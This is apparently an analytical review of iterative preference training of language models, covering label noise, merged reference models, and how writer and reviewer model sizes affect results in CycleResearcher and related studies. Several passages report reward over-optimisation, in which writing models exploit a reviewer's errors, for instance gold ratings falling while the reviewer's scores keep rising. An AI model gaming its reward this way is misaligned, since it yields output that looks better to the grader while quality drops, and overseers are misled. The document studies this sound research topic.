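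There is less evidence about creative writing. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) found that standard preference methods raised the reward on creative tasks but often cut variety substantially, and that training on pairs chosen for both variety and quality improved both. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that any method which rewards each answer with a single number tends to reduce variety, though DPO and GRPO do so in different ways.

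A reviewer that imitates people perfectly might add to the loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that annotators tend to prefer answers to which a language model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on their preferences therefore favours conventional text, and collecting more preferences doesn't help. Peer reviewers may similarly prefer familiar kinds of paper. But the same paper reports that some models produce text more varied than the human text they are meant to match, so the loss isn't inevitable.

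Results also depend on what one measures. Roe and colleagues tracked a model's branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text:

$$B=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right)$$

averaged in the exponent over several answers to the same prompt. A value of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In the lucky runs under continued DPO, the branching factor rose as the trait grew, and it fell sharply only in the three runs that lost coherence. Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification is distinct from a collapse in variety. But a model can find many ways to word an answer while bringing good luck into all of them. As with the stories about galactic empires, that kind of sameness is visible only across different prompts.

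### Noisy labels and a merged reference model

Fu and Xue studied drift caused by random errors. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on requests for help, using three rounds of DPO. The reward model UltraRM labelled the pairs, and in the main experiment Fu and Xue then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10% of them. In that experiment, the length-controlled win rate of ordinary iterative DPO against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in round two to 23.4% in round three, as mentioned earlier.

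This doesn't look like gaming, because UltraRM's scores fell too, from 0.621 to 0.589, almost back to the fine-tuned model's 0.582. Random swaps also don't give a model a consistent error to exploit. With 10% of labels wrong, the correct ones outnumber them nine to one, so the errors should slow learning rather than reverse it. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors accumulating across rounds, because a model that has fitted some wrong labels becomes the next round's reference, and training then treats its errors as the baseline. All three rounds seem to have used the same prompts, which could also have contributed.

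Their remedy builds the reference from every checkpoint so far. It averages the models' internal weights directly,

$$\theta^*=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights after round $t$, and the shares $\alpha_t$ are positive and sum to one. If one internal weight is 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 in three successive models and the shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the merged value is 1.62. The merged model lags behind the latest one, so DPO measures each new departure from a point nearer the start.

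A short extra training step sets each checkpoint's share in the merged model, while the checkpoints themselves stay frozen. This step trains the shares so that the merged model gives chosen answers a higher probability than rejected ones, with a bonus for spreading the shares evenly. Without the bonus, nearly all the share went to one checkpoint. With it, the length-controlled win rate reached 38.8% in round three, compared with 31.6% for a plain average of the checkpoints.

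Fu and Xue repeated the experiment with different amounts of label noise. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won against the fine-tuned model it started from. The two methods are identical in round one.

| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Ordinary, round 2 | Ordinary, round 3 | Merged, round 2 | Merged, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
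| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, ordinary DPO didn't decline over three rounds, which supports the idea that noise caused the fall. But merging still helped by nearly seven points, so it must do something besides limit the build-up of errors. At 50% label noise, where the labels carry no information, neither method learned anything.

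By the earlier estimate, CycleReviewer preferred the worse draft in about a third of CycleResearcher's pairs, which is close to the 30% row. The comparison is loose because a reviewer makes most of its mistakes on drafts of nearly equal quality, where they do less harm than random swaps. But some of its mistakes will be systematic, and averaging checkpoints that have all learned the same mistake doesn't remove it.

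The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It comes from one small model and three rounds, and the win rates are against the fine-tuned model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano. UltraRM, which provided the other measure, had also labelled the training pairs. With 1,000 test prompts, the drop from 61.5% to 59.7% could be chance, although the fall from 57.4% to 51.1% on a second set of prompts is less likely to be. Fu and Xue also seem to have chosen the strength of the evenness bonus by its win rate on the same test. The merged method won 68.4% of comparisons at the chosen strength but 64.8% at the largest they tried, barely more than the 63.7% for a plain average.

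### What each restraint gives up

Restarting from the initial model is the simplest protection against drift, but it lowers the factor from $1+k$ to $k$ for good habits as well as bad ones, so the model has to relearn every improvement from each round's data. Wolf and colleagues' simulation showed the same trade-off. Developers who restart usually compensate by carrying data forward instead of weights, as Meta's team did with its growing collection of human preferences.

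A milder version keeps the latest weights but measures departures from the original reference model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how this affects performance in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained four small models to summarise online posts and judged the results with another reward model. Under DPO, moving the reference during training changed the win rate by less than two points in either direction. Under GRPO, keeping the reference fixed could lower the win rate much more. A 1-billion-parameter model won 78.1% of comparisons with a moving reference and 62.2% with a fixed one.

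Merging keeps more of the progress, in exchange for storage and computation. Each checkpoint of a 123-billion-parameter model takes up about 246 gigabytes at the usual precision. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, went further at Google DeepMind. In every round they trained several copies of a model separately by reinforcement learning, merged them, and then moved the result part of the way back towards the round's starting point:

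$$\theta_{\text{next}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}$$

With $\eta=0.5$, the next round starts halfway between the two. This gave higher rewards for the same distance from the original model, but each round required several full training runs. It also slows the drift without capping it, because the starting point advances every round.

A merged reference does not necessarily keep a model close to its starting point. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* (Chegini et al., 2024) used a merged reference with three other small models and got better results than ordinary reinforcement learning, partly because the models could move further from where they began. That extra movement may be a drawback for a developer worried about drift in style. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba) uses a running average of the model as the reference, which avoids storing every checkpoint.

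Fresh prompts protect against overfitting to a fixed set of tasks. In *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), each of three training rounds used a different part of the prompt set. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.4% to 40.0%, 42.2% and 42.4% after successive rounds with DPO, and to 38.9%, 41.2% and 42.0% with SimPO. The gains shrank, but performance did not collapse in the third round as it did when Chen and colleagues reused their prompts.

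However, new prompts don't change what the reviewer prefers. *From Lists to Emojis* also appears to have divided its prompts among the rounds, and the formatting bias still grew. Prompts can also run out. CycleResearcher had enough for only three rounds without repeats.

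## Comparisons across model sizes

Of the three CycleResearcher models that Weng and colleagues trained, the largest scored lowest. In the later version of the paper, CycleReviewer's mean score was 5.36 for the 12B model's papers, 5.38 for the 72B's and 5.15 for the 123B's. The earlier version reported a mean of 5.13 for the 123B and an acceptance rate of 21.19%, which Weng and colleagues still show on their project page. The table uses the later overall scores, but the 123B's three sub-scores, which are out of four, come from the earlier version.

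| Papers | Base model | Mean score | Accepted | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher 12B | Mistral-Nemo | 5.36 | 35.13% | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.60 |
| CycleResearcher 72B | Qwen2.5 | 5.38 | 33.64% | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.55 |
| CycleResearcher 123B | Mistral-Large-2 | 5.15 | 24.28% | 2.70 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| Human preprints | – | 5.24 | 29.63% | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.57 |
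| Human conference papers | – | 5.69 | – | 2.83 | 2.91 | 2.72 |

The 12B and 72B models are effectively tied. The 123B model's acceptance rate is nearly 11 percentage points lower than the 12B's. If CycleReviewer scored one paper for each of the 802 test examples, that gap is almost five standard errors. If it scored 200 papers per model, the gap is a little over two. The fully trained 123B scored about the same as the 12B did before any preference training.

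The larger models lead on presentation, and the 12B model leads slightly on contribution. The human experts' ratings suggested that CycleReviewer scores presentation much as people do but overrates contribution, so its presentation scores, where the larger models lead, are more trustworthy.

The sub-scores don't explain why the 123B came last. In the earlier version, the 123B was within 0.02 of the 72B on all three sub-scores but 0.25 behind overall. Conference papers beat preprints by 0.45 overall and by 0.11 to 0.15 on each sub-score, so an overall gap of 0.25 would normally come with sub-score gaps of about 0.07. Either CycleReviewer marked the 123B's papers down for something outside the three criteria, or its overall scores are noisier than they look.

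### What differed besides size

No two of the models differ only in size. The 12B and 123B started from Mistral models, and the 72B from Alibaba's Qwen series. The choice of series can matter more than the number of parameters. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers would receive more citations. After the same kind of training, a 7B Qwen2.5 model reached 76.6% accuracy and an 8B Llama model 57.9%. The 32B Qwen2.5 model scored only 4.9 points higher than the 7B.

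The 12B and 123B models come from the same developer, but Weng and colleagues trained the 12B on longer texts. They limited fine-tuning texts to 32,000 tokens for the 12B and 24,000 for the two larger models, and preference texts to 18,000 and 10,000 tokens respectively. For a 28,000-token draft, the preference loss therefore covered about 64% of the text for the 12B and 36% for the larger models. They cut texts from the end, so the larger models had even less opportunity to learn from results sections and conclusions.

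The difference could be greater still if the limit included the prompt. Forty references with abstracts of 200 tokens each would take 8,000 tokens, leaving 10,000 for the draft with the 12B and 2,000 with the others. However, the shorter limit can't be the whole explanation, because the 72B had the same limit and matched the 12B.

All three models were also trained with the same learning rates and the same number of fine-tuning steps. A learning rate that suits a 12B model may be too high or too low for one ten times as large. If so, the comparison partly measures how well settings chosen for one model suit another.

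The largest gap in the evidence is that the ablation covers only the 12B model, where preference training added 0.24 points. The 123B model might have started at 4.9 and gained as much, or started at 5.3 and got worse. Without scores from before training or between rounds, the final scores can't show whether larger models gain less from the loop.

Favouritism by the reviewer is unlikely to explain why the 123B writer came last. CycleReviewer and the 123B writer both started from Mistral-Large-2, and AI judges often favour text that resembles their own. That bias would have raised the 123B writer's scores, so without it the model might have trailed by more.

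### The writing model's size

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI compared writing models of 1.2B and 6B parameters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a 6B reward model as the measure of true quality, trained smaller reviewers to imitate its choices, and then optimised both writing models against the same reviewer. The 6B writing model wrote better throughout but improved less from its starting point. True quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model for both sizes. The reviewer also overrated the two models by nearly the same amount, so the larger one was no more prone to gaming the reviewer in this experiment.

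Tong and colleagues found a hint of the opposite pattern for gains, in a task close to CycleResearcher's. Their writing model, Scientific Thinker, reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up study. The reviewer, Scientific Judge, is one of their citation predictors. It compares every pair in a group of $G$ proposals, and each proposal's reward is its share of wins:

$$r_i=\frac{\text{number of wins}}{G-1}$$

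Tong and colleagues then used GRPO to train 4B and 30B versions of the writing model on these rewards, both against the same 4B reviewer. Three other language models voted on whether each trained model's proposals had more potential than those of its untrained version. The trained 30B model won 81.5% of comparisons on papers from the training period and 83.0% on later ones, compared with 76.5% and 76.0% for the 4B model.

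With 200 papers in each test, the combined difference of six points is about two standard errors. The larger model probably gained at least as much as the smaller one, but it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so its parameter count overstates its effective size. The voting models judged proposals that nobody had carried out, so the result reflects how promising the ideas sounded.

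Creative-writing experiments across several model sizes are harder to interpret. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained four models with GRPO, using one reviewer for literary quality and another to check instructions such as word limits. The method lowers the score of any draft that breaks an instruction until it falls below its group's average. Suppose three drafts have scores that total 19, and one of them scores 8 but exceeds the word limit. Subtracting 4 leaves that draft at 4, below the new average of 5, so training makes it less likely.

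The table compares this method with a fixed average of the two reviewers' scores. WritingBench results are scores out of ten. WriteEval results are the share of comparisons won against reference answers that experts had picked as the best of six.

| Writing model | WritingBench, fixed average | WritingBench, RLMR | WriteEval, fixed average | WriteEval, RLMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, based on Llama | 5.68 | 7.41 | 1.46% | 3.57% |
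| 8B, Qwen3 | 7.61 | 8.13 | 26.64% | 31.69% |
| 32B, Qwen2.5 | 7.13 | 7.93 | 6.40% | 11.56% |
| 72B, Qwen2.5 | 6.43 | 7.81 | 10.22% | 17.18% |

RLMR scored higher than the fixed average at every size, so its advantage isn't confined to small models. As with CycleResearcher, parameter counts alone could suggest that large models write worse, because the newer 8B Qwen model beat the 72B on both tests. But the two 8B models differ by 28 percentage points on WriteEval, so size isn't the only difference that matters. The two Qwen2.5 models don't show a consistent effect of size either, since the 72B is ahead on WriteEval and slightly behind on WritingBench. Liao and colleagues give scores from before training only for the 32B, so the table doesn't show which size gained most from training as a whole.

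#### Which sizes are more stable?

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that smaller models were less stable in an early study of over-optimisation in DPO, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise online posts, using DPO and two related losses, each with seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a model close to its reference. Under the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its reference and began to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to both, and with one of the losses it showed little or no decline. But many 6.9B runs with weaker constraints peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data.

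The small models also relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a summary predicted its gain in log-probability over the reference model, and the prediction was most accurate for the weakest models. They suggest that a model with limited capacity picks up the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected texts.

This is compatible with the OpenAI result. Rafailov and colleagues used a fixed set of human preferences with no separate reviewer, so each model had to learn both what people prefer and how to write it, and a larger model had an advantage in both. In a loop like CycleResearcher's, making the writing model larger doesn't improve the reviews, because a different model writes them.

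Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found less stability at larger sizes, under some conditions, in an experiment with separate reviewers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, they trained Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 8B parameters to write short stories. At each step of online DPO, the model wrote two new stories for each of 192 prompts, and a reviewer compared each pair in both orders. A 32B "gold" model, trained on votes for stories on Reddit, rated the saved versions of each writing model in place of readers. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons.

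Raychev and colleagues used two kinds of reviewer. An answer-only reviewer names the better story immediately, and was trained to copy the gold model's verdicts. A thinking reviewer writes out its reasoning first, and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the same verdict as the gold model.

With a 4B thinking reviewer, the 0.6B and 1.7B writing models were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. The 4B writing model peaked around step 320 and the 8B around step 130. The 8B reached the highest peak of the four but had lost some of that gain by the end of training. With a 4B answer-only reviewer, the 8B didn't peak until step 450.

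These early peaks may be compatible with the findings of Gao and colleagues, who measured distance from the starting model. Raychev and colleagues reported their peaks in training steps, and a larger model might cover the same distance in fewer steps. The surviving records of distance in the story experiment are too heavily processed to check this.

Over-optimisation of this kind seems unlikely to explain the 123B CycleResearcher's low score. The 8B story writer peaked only after about 50,000 stories, which is as many drafts as CycleResearcher would produce in 12 rounds.

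### The reviewer's size

Larger reviewers usually judge better. The table below gives the accuracy of Tong and colleagues' citation predictors in the Qwen2.5 series. A model gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right paper in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The second row uses pairs of conference submissions, where the right answer is the paper with the higher review scores.

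| Accuracy (%) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More-cited paper | 61.9 | 72.8 | 76.6 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| Higher-scored ICLR submission | 73.7 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 85.4 | 84.8 |

Accuracy improves with size mostly among the smaller models. Above 14B, accuracy on citations rises by less than two points, and accuracy on review scores doesn't rise. Training raised the citation accuracy of the newer 4B Qwen3 model from 58.1% to 77.3%, slightly above that of the trained 7B in the table. Tong and colleagues' 30B writing model had a win rate of 81.5% on papers from the training period when they used the trained 4B as its reviewer, and 73.0% when they used the untrained 4B.

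Higher accuracy on existing papers doesn't guarantee better training, as the comparison of scalar and pairwise reviewers showed earlier. More direct evidence comes from experiments that train a writing model against reviewers of different sizes. Gao and colleagues did this with reviewers from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and a 1.2B writing model. They found that true quality under reinforcement learning followed

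$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and $R(d)$ is the gain in true quality. The constant $a$ was nearly the same for every reviewer, while $b$, which controls how soon the gains run out, depended on the reviewer's size. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R(d^*)=b\,d^*$$

A small change in $b$ has a large effect on how far training can safely go. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4, with a gain of 1.36. If a larger reviewer lowers $b$ to 0.4, the peak moves to a divergence of about 20, nearly three times as far, and the gain rises by about a third to 1.79. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why reviewer size might matter little over a few cautious rounds and much more in a long run.

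The story experiment by Raychev and colleagues extends the comparison to reviewers that are language models. The table shows the average of the five highest gold ratings in each run.

| Writing model | Reviewer | Answer-only reviewer | Thinking reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | 1326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

Replacing a 4B answer-only reviewer with a 14B one raised the 4B writing model's rating by 163 points. At that gap, the gold model would prefer stories from the model trained with the 14B reviewer about 72% of the time. With thinking reviewers, the writing model's rating rose with reviewer size up to 8B, then fell slightly at 14B. That drop may be due to chance, because each rating comes from one training run and the uncertainty in such differences is often 50 points or more either way.

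Across the whole experiment, a fitted line rises by 136 points for each doubling in the size of an answer-only reviewer and by 176 for each doubling in the size of the writing model. The 136 points come from training, because all the runs in the reviewer comparison began from the same 4B writing model. Larger writing models already write better stories before training, so the 176 points combine that initial advantage with whatever training added.

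Thinking reviewers agreed with the gold model more often than answer-only reviewers at every size, but answer-only reviewers produced the higher-rated writing model in seven of eight comparisons. Writing models trained with answer-only reviewers also lost fewer points between their peak and final versions, an average of 60 compared with 130 under thinking reviewers. In the run with a 4B thinking reviewer and a 4B writing model, the gold rating fell from 803 to 501 after step 320 while the reviewer's rating of the stories kept rising. (Those gold ratings come from a separate comparison and aren't on the same scale as the table.) Extra training raised one 4B thinking reviewer's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3% but made it worse at training the writing model.

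The main doubt about these results is whether the 32B gold model is a good judge of writing. Every reviewer learned to imitate it, so a larger reviewer may only be a closer copy. The gold model also rated repetitive writing highly. In the run with a 4B answer-only reviewer and a 4B writing model, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version had the same opening line. The results therefore show that a larger reviewer helps a writing model get higher ratings from the gold model, but human readers might not prefer the stories.

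#### Size cannot replace preference data

A large reviewer trained on few judgements may still be easy to exploit. Gao and colleagues found that reviewers of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that larger ones didn't pass this threshold much sooner. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on what preference data can support. If true quality has a standard deviation of $s$ across responses, the average gain is at most

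$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reviewer, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons provide no more information to guide optimisation, and continuing risks exploiting the reviewer's errors. With $p=1$, 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 9.9, and 100,000 support about 12.2. This tenfold increase in data raises the maximum gain by only 11%.

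Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with reviewers of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, trained on up to 300,000 choices made by a 70B reward model. They applied best-of-n selection and exponential reweighting to responses from a fixed 4B model. The square-root formula fitted well for all three reviewer sizes.

The limit applies to reviewers of any size, but only if the qualities of different responses are independent. A judgement of one paper then gives no information about papers outside the comparisons. A large language model is useful as a reviewer largely because it can generalise from one paper to another, so the formula probably understates the benefit of size.

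### The gap between writing model and reviewer

In the CycleResearcher experiment, the reviewer was ten times the size of the smallest writing model and the same size as the largest, which had 123B parameters. The largest model might have gained less because its reviewer wasn't larger than it was.

Other experiments show that a loop can work without a larger reviewer. Yuan and colleagues' 70B model and Wu and colleagues' 8B model both improved over their rounds while grading themselves. Tong and colleagues' 30B writing model learned from a reviewer with about a seventh of its parameters. A small specialised reviewer can evidently detect differences that a larger general model doesn't yet take into account when it writes. However, Tong and colleagues didn't publish scores from during training, so it is unclear whether the 30B model had already passed its peak.

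A reviewer larger than the writing model can bring further gains. In the story experiment, the 4B writing model did better with a 14B answer-only reviewer than with an 8B one. But Raychev and colleagues found no general rule for dividing a fixed total of 12 billion parameters between the two models. With answer-only reviewers, an 8B writing model and a 4B reviewer beat a 4B writing model and an 8B reviewer by 132 points. With thinking reviewers, the 4B writing model and 8B reviewer won by 86 points. The 8B writing model and 4B thinking reviewer was also the pair that peaked at step 130, which fits the idea that a strong writing model finds a weak reviewer's faults sooner.

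The fitted line can't show whether the gap itself matters. If $W$ and $V$ are the sizes of the writing model and the reviewer, the part of the answer-only fit that depends on size can take either of two forms:

$$176\log_2 W+136\log_2 V=312\log_2 W+136\log_2\frac{V}{W}$$

One explanation is that the gains depend on the reviewer's size, and another is that they depend on its size relative to the writing model. Both lead to the same predictions. To tell them apart, researchers would need to look for a threshold, such as gains that shrink once the reviewer is no longer the larger model. They would have to vary both sizes in combination, but Raychev and colleagues varied each one while holding the other at 4B.

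CycleResearcher could be used to test whether a reviewer has to be larger than the writing model to be useful. Writing models of 12B and 123B would each be trained once with a 12B reviewer and once with a 123B reviewer, and the same independent judges would score them before and after training. If the reviewer does have to be larger, replacing the 12B reviewer with the 123B one should help the 12B writing model and do little for the 123B one. If only the reviewer's own ability matters, both writing models should benefit. Both would need the same text limits and separately tuned learning rates.
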